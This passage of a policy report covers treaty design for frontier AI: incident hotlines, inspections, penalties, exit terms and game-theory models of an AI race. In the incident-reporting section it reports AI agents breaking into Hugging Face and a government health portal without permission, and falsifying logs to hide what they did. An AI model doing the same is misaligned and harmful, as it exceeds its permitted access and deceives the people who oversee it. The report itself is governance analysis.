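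All methods that depend on people will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a hidden data centre might then need only a few technicians, none of whom understood the work. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Restrictions on research are also easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A country that already spies on its scientists would gain an international excuse for doing so. Governments whose only aim is to have frontier models tested have good reason to leave research bans out of the treaty and accept that its thresholds will need frequent revision.

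### Reporting incidents across borders

Even a treaty with perfect inspections would need a way to handle accidents. An incident report notifies an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Between rival countries, such reports can also keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* gives this as one purpose of the US-China channel.

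According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A foreign government that found falsified logs on its own network would probably suspect a hostile state. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

Negotiators first need to decide which incidents trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts between governments, but it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A treaty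 could require companies to report every unauthorised entry to their own government, which would then warn any other country whose systems the agent had entered or might enter.

The reporting deadline should run from when a company has good reason to suspect its own system, because waiting until the company is certain would give it a reason to investigate slowly. The company could send the basic facts within 24 hours and a fuller account within a week. California's SB 53, as enacted, generally allows 15 days, which is much too long when an agent may still be running.

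Each country needs one office to receive these reports, with engineers on duty at all hours. If the incident involved nuclear command systems, the office would have to reach the country's leaders quickly. The sender should say whether the agent is still active, which accounts it has used and how to block it. The receiving office should confirm receipt and report what it finds. Afterwards, both sides should agree on a written account and inform any other country the agent affected. They would have to protect the details, since a report can reveal a victim's weaknesses or show others how to repeat the attack.

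A hotline can make matters worse if developers don't have to report incidents to their own governments. Suppose an American developer's AI agent enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai on Monday, and the hospital shuts down on Tuesday. Chinese officials call Washington, where the duty officer truthfully answers that the US government knows nothing about it. The developer discovers the cause on Thursday but has no duty to tell anyone. By then, Chinese officials may have decided that the Americans were lying.

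The researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House's voluntary accord with the companies sets no reporting deadlines either. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. China's government has more power over its companies, but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the country's best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs.

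Public information isn't enough to check compliance. American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information on new risks, while none of the Chinese ones did. The Chinese companies may tell their government more than they tell the public, but an American official could not know that.

The two governments should be able to use the hotline to ask questions as well as send warnings, because the victim may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did. A government that is asked whether an attack came from its territory should be able to order its developers to search their logs within a day. Both governments need domestic laws that allow this before the hotline can work properly.

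The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Those governments controlled the forces they were discussing, but the next AI incident will probably begin inside a private company. Governments can also easily abandon such arrangements, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement that had no means of enforcement.

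### Responding to a breach

Governments should be careful not to treat suspicious data as proof. Suppose sensors cover 1,000 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules. The sensors detect 90% of violators and wrongly flag 1% of compliant sites. On average they will flag about two violators and ten compliant sites, so most flags will be false. A flag should lead to a question or an inspection, and never directly to a penalty.

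The following steps would suit a treaty on testing, whose members could skip some of them in an emergency.

| Response | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a correction | A report is late or a register has a gap | The country stalls |
| Inspect | The explanation does not fit the evidence | Inspectors learn secrets, or the owner clears the site first |
| Publish a finding, with a deadline for repairs | Inspectors confirm a breach | The accused government refuses to back down in public |
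| Stop accepting the country's test results | Its regulator misses the deadline | Careful developers suffer for another company's breach |
| Close markets to its models | The breach continues | Customers lose services they depend on, and the country retaliates |
| Stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines | The breach is deliberate and dangerous | The country builds its own supply and leaves the treaty |

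If a single developer is at fault and its government is trying to stop it, the other members should penalize the developer. They should penalize the country only if its government refuses to act or is itself responsible. They should also set a written condition for lifting each penalty, since a government has little reason to repair a breach if the sanctions will continue anyway.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Inspectors could then demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If the sensors in the example wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites instead of 1%, and all the sites were in one country, there would be about 50 false alarms, too many for the inspectors to check with 20 visits a year.

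The treaty's executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse an inspection requested by another member, although no member has ever requested one. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for this veto, but smaller members would then depend on what those agencies chose to share.

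How well cutting off chips works as a penalty depends on the target. A country that imports all its chips would soon feel the effects. China already faces American limits on advanced chips, so further limits would take less away from it and would give it another reason to become self-sufficient. A cut-off also doesn't affect the chips a country already owns, and 10,000 of those can perform 10^24 operations in three days.

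A false accusation is most dangerous when the response is military force. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, members would promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after another country has bombed one of its data centres, especially if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Ending the limits and leaving the treaty

A country may want to leave a treaty to avoid penalties, because the danger has passed, or because a rival outside the treaty is catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty that caps training compute could provide for these cases. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

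Finke considers several tests for relaxing an AI limit, and each has problems. Governments could wait for a period without serious incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one, and a quiet period with today's models would not prove that stronger ones were safe. They could rely on a council of experts, but might later disagree with its judgement. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

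Finke recommends that the limits last for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit on computing power would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much computation after five years. A treaty without research restrictions would therefore need a body that could tighten the limit during those years as well as relax it at the end.

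Finke also disagrees with Scher and colleagues about withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members have time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building one. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

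Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking machines, and could still face military action afterwards. These terms would discourage members from building up their industry and then leaving, but they might also discourage countries from joining at all. A government determined to build superintelligence could also refuse to give up its chips. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions have not made it disarm.

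The length of the notice period matters less than what happens to the chips during it, since a country that keeps a large data centre can break the limit within days of leaving. Inspectors should stay in the data centres until the last day. Members should also agree in advance which chips, services and markets a departing country would lose, so that it knows the consequences before it gives notice.

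## Why states have struggled to agree

States have no binding rules for frontier developers, even though they already run inspections, trade penalties and exit clauses under other treaties. There are several explanations for this failure, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, better inspections would help two governments that distrust each other, but would not persuade a government that wants to race.

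### Two versions of the race

Suppose two states, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, from 0 to 5, with the leader's score first.

| Outcome | Each fears restraining alone | The leader prefers racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Leader restrains, follower races | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
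| Leader races, follower restrains | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |

In the first game, each state does best by copying the other. If its rival restrains, restraint scores 4 and racing scores 3. If its rival races, restraint scores 0 and racing scores 2. Both would rather restrain together than race, but either may race out of fear. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, it should restrain only if:

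4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so p > 2/3

If inspectors would detect a breach early enough for the state that restrained to partly catch up, restraining alone would score 1 instead of 0, and the required probability would fall to one half. Verification can therefore make agreement easier even if it deters no one from cheating.

In the second game, the leader races whatever the follower does, and the follower then races too. The leader would refuse a treaty even if it were certain the follower would obey, because it prefers a race (3) to mutual restraint (2). It would join only if the scores changed, for example because it feared accidents more or was rewarded for joining.

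The better-known prisoner's dilemma lies between these games. If racing alone scored 5 for both states in the first game, each would race whatever the other did, although both would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Trust would not be enough to secure restraint, but a penalty of more than one point for cheating would be.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes AI competition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that view, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead describe a trust dilemma, because a race would raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if a disaster would hurt a state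 equally whoever caused it, that harm does not affect the state's choice between racing and waiting, so the fear of coming second determines the choice. Which model fits depends largely on whether a state's own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

In his speeches, Trump opposes global rules on the ground that the United States is ahead, which fits the second game. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation again in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but announced "joint guardrails" with China the next day. A government can evidently play one game over the pace of development and another over accidents.

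China's calls for coordination fit the first game on accidents, but they fit it less well on the pace of development. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A country that is behind may see mutual restraint as a way of keeping it there. Most signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish Call have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would share the losses from a disaster without being players in either game. All of this evidence comes from public statements, and a government that wants concessions has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to race.

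### What formal models add

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before states would pause. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and call the cost of losing control C. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and a low value (0.1) for uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable if:

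C ≥ (1 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

Each state would pause even if its rival raced if:

C ≥ (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

Both states race below 1.6 and are in the trust game between 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make restraint easier.

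The model also implies that the leading country becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows, because it expects to win anyway. The United States leads and rejects limits, so its government may think its lead is small, value winning more, or worry less about losing control. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single player making one decision. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

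An older model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, explains why rivals cut corners. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and μ is no greater than e × n:

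chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. If two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to about 67%, because close rivals have the most to gain from taking risks.

These figures depend on the strong assumptions that every team chooses its safety level once, that less safety always means more speed, and that the first AI decides everything. The model also leaves out governments, so it cannot explain why they fail to regulate the teams.

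Treaty reports and inspections would tell rivals more about each other, which could either slow a race or speed it up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real developers also adjust as they go, so this model is a better guide than one in which firms choose their speed only once. It supports requiring developers to report internal models, although disclosing a near tie could still tempt both sides to hurry.

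Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, argue in Lawfare that the "AI race" is a false picture because AI competition has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon spread. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy its models' abilities. If leads are this short, the option of racing alone deserves a lower score in the table.

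Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. They doubt that AI which improves itself would give one country a permanent lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold. This makes a longer lead more plausible than it seemed when Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, although a rival with similar tools would speed up too. The belief that one country could gain a permanent lead can influence governments even if it is false. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, producing the race both feared.

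Rivalry best explains the American and Chinese positions, but not those of other states. Britain, Japan, India and Brazil have no lead over the two powers to protect, yet they have not agreed on binding rules among themselves either.

### Distrust and trade secrets

Governments may want restraint but doubt they could verify it. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. The two governments met less than two weeks later to discuss an alert system, but Lim and Kok point out that such contacts have failed before. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

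Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an AI race encourages secrecy, which makes this problem worse.

Secrecy helps explain why governments avoid intrusive inspections, but it is a weaker explanation for why they have avoided modest duties. Many possible rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would not reveal model weights. States have also been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, even though it involves no laboratory inspections.

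### Disagreement about the danger

Governments that think disaster unlikely have little reason to give anything up to prevent it, and experts disagree about how likely it is. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Developers also control most of the evidence. Chatham House observes that few bodies outside the companies can evaluate models independently, and that rules cannot be enforced when governments dispute the facts about compliance.

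Governments that accept the danger have not always acted on it. Burnham's government, for example, still has no law requiring developers to test their models. The Trump administration rejects global control of AI but has reportedly held back American models on security grounds, so it seems to want power over dangerous models without sharing it.

### Access and a voice

Countries without frontier developers depend on foreign models, chips and data centres. Chatham House thinks this dependence has made middle powers less keen on strict rules and led many poorer countries to put access first. A defence and technology adviser writing in The Indian Express recommends that India join any open framework but support oversight only if access to computing power and models is fair. Britain temporarily lost access to American models in 2026, so even close allies have reason to worry.

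The United States and China both offer other countries ways to cooperate on AI. In November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China offers its own partnerships and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

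Dependence on foreign AI does not always stop a government from speaking out, however. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the American declaration and the Norwegian and Finnish Call. Kenya and South Africa, which depend heavily on foreign AI, also signed the Call.

### Companies and domestic politics

Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million a year. France and Germany won weaker rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they feared for their competitiveness. In the United States, lobbyists have invoked China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Politicians of both parties also invoke China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

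In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both warned the Security Council about the dangers of AI, and the leaders of several American developers supported slowing frontier AI development, as Fudenberg and Koh note. The administration still refused international rules. If industry resistance were the main obstacle, the companies' change of position should have influenced the administration more.

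Company leaders may support a principle in public while their lobbyists fight its details, and investors and chipmakers have their own interests. Voters have not forced governments to act either. In one poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but this does not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

### Slow treaties and fast technology

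Negotiations on cyberspace suggest that diplomacy is too slow. UN experts took from 2004 to 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, and the next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and open to all members, the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The Indian Express concludes that the main adversaries must take part in negotiating norms, and that a process this long cannot keep up with AI.

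Ratification adds more time. Members of the tobacco-control treaty adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. After a similar delay, an AI model that was at the frontier when a treaty was adopted would be long obsolete.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, also seem to have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, a Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva extended the work by two years. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving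 faster than diplomacy".

Drafting did not hold up the talks on autonomous weapons. States had already agreed by consensus on a draft text, and more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee in October. At the conference, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

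The consensus rule let a minority of states decide the result of the talks on AI weapons. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as leading the opposition from the first day. The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was open to a new protocol. Britain will be asking for rules on frontier developers a year after resisting binding rules on AI weapons, and other delegations may bring this up.

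The new mandate leaves the legal form open, so the experts could still recommend a binding protocol. States can also negotiate outside a forum that requires consensus, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China did not join that treaty.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

States can act quickly when the main powers want the result. The Montreal Protocol took effect within two years of its adoption, and countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances under it, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org.

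A few large companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and they could develop substitutes. American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, so neither game in the table described the leading producer's situation. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, after an amendment in 1990, a fund to help them pay.

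Like the chemicals phased out under the Montreal Protocol, frontier AI comes from a few companies, so negotiators could copy the protocol's trade restrictions and its fund for developing countries. They cannot copy its use of substitutes. A refrigerator works with a different gas, but a government that wants the most capable model will not accept a less capable one as an equivalent. The protocol is therefore a more encouraging precedent for testing duties, which leave developers with a product to sell, than for limits on capability.

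### Which treaties achieve their aims

A treaty may have no effect even after states sign it. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus.

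In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, with or without enforcement. They found no significant overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

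Treaties from smaller forums also tended to do better. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from signing, smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date a treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and contacts during negotiations may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps.

These averages come from studies that mostly could not assign treaties at random. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and some may sign because they already intend to comply, or because they want praise without changing anything. For example, the review linked the UN convention on children's rights to more child labour, but this does not prove that the convention caused it. The review also acknowledges that some fields lack rigorous studies. An average can also hide an important exception, such as the success of the Montreal Protocol.

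The review still gives Britain a reason to doubt that openness alone would be enough for the Manchester Compact, and a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad gives it another. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that most interviewees in four wealthy countries reported no significant policy change because of the code, either after 11 months or after four years. An AI agreement that made market access depend on compliance would be more like the treaties that work, but nobody has tested whether their success would carry over to AI.

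### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governments, scientists and the companies themselves issued warnings afterward, but states did not agree on a treaty.

Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that these incidents were too small, since nobody died, security staff contained the damage, and most voters noticed no effect on their lives. But if people can dismiss any incident that doesn't produce a treaty as not serious enough, the claim may become impossible to test. A more useful version would specify beforehand what kind of harm should change which government's position.

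Within about ten weeks of the break-in, 22 leaders had signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call, and the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. Smaller shocks like these incidents can apparently lead governments to issue declarations and set up emergency contacts without making them willing to accept binding duties.

Past cases give mixed evidence about whether a crisis leads to effective international rules. The SARS outbreak of 2003 prompted 196 countries to agree to binding International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. The regulations failed to produce an effective response to COVID-19, partly because governments lacked commitment and the rules lacked enforcement, according to *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of efforts to write a pandemic treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, spread its standards to most of the world without waiting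 for a financial catastrophe.

A serious AI incident could make agreement harder. If two governments blamed each other's developers, both might hide evidence and speed up military work. The Financial Action Task Force could respond quickly to the September 2001 attacks because it already had members, staff and a way to adopt standards. Governments that started drafting rules only after an AI disaster would have to settle definitions and testing methods while frightened and short of time.

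### What a negotiator can change

Negotiators will not end the rivalry between the United States and China or determine exactly how likely a disaster is, but the scores in the table are easier to change.

| Obstacle | What a negotiator can change | What to take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The loss from restraining alone; the rewards for joining | The two powers will keep competing |
| Secrecy | The order of duties, starting with those that reveal little | Neither power will hand over its best models' weights |
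| Disagreement about risk | The shared evidence, through joint tests and incident inquiries | Experts will still disagree about the worst outcomes |
| Dependence on foreign AI | Offers of access, training and votes | Most states will not have a frontier developer |
| Domestic politics | How much of the text needs new laws; contacts with opposition parties | Trump's term runs until January 2029, and a formal US treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate |
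| Speed | The size of the forum, its voting rule and how it amends technical limits | AI will keep changing during the talks |

The order in which states join can matter too. In a statistical model described by the Mershon Center, a research institute at Ohio State University, Russia would have had only an estimated 40% chance of joining the 1992 climate convention if the United States had not acted first. The estimate does not prove what Russia would have done, and the convention committed Russia to little. But it suggests that a rival's signature can encourage a major power to join as well as alarm it. Negotiators who cannot get Washington and Beijing to sign together should therefore still try to get one of them to sign first.
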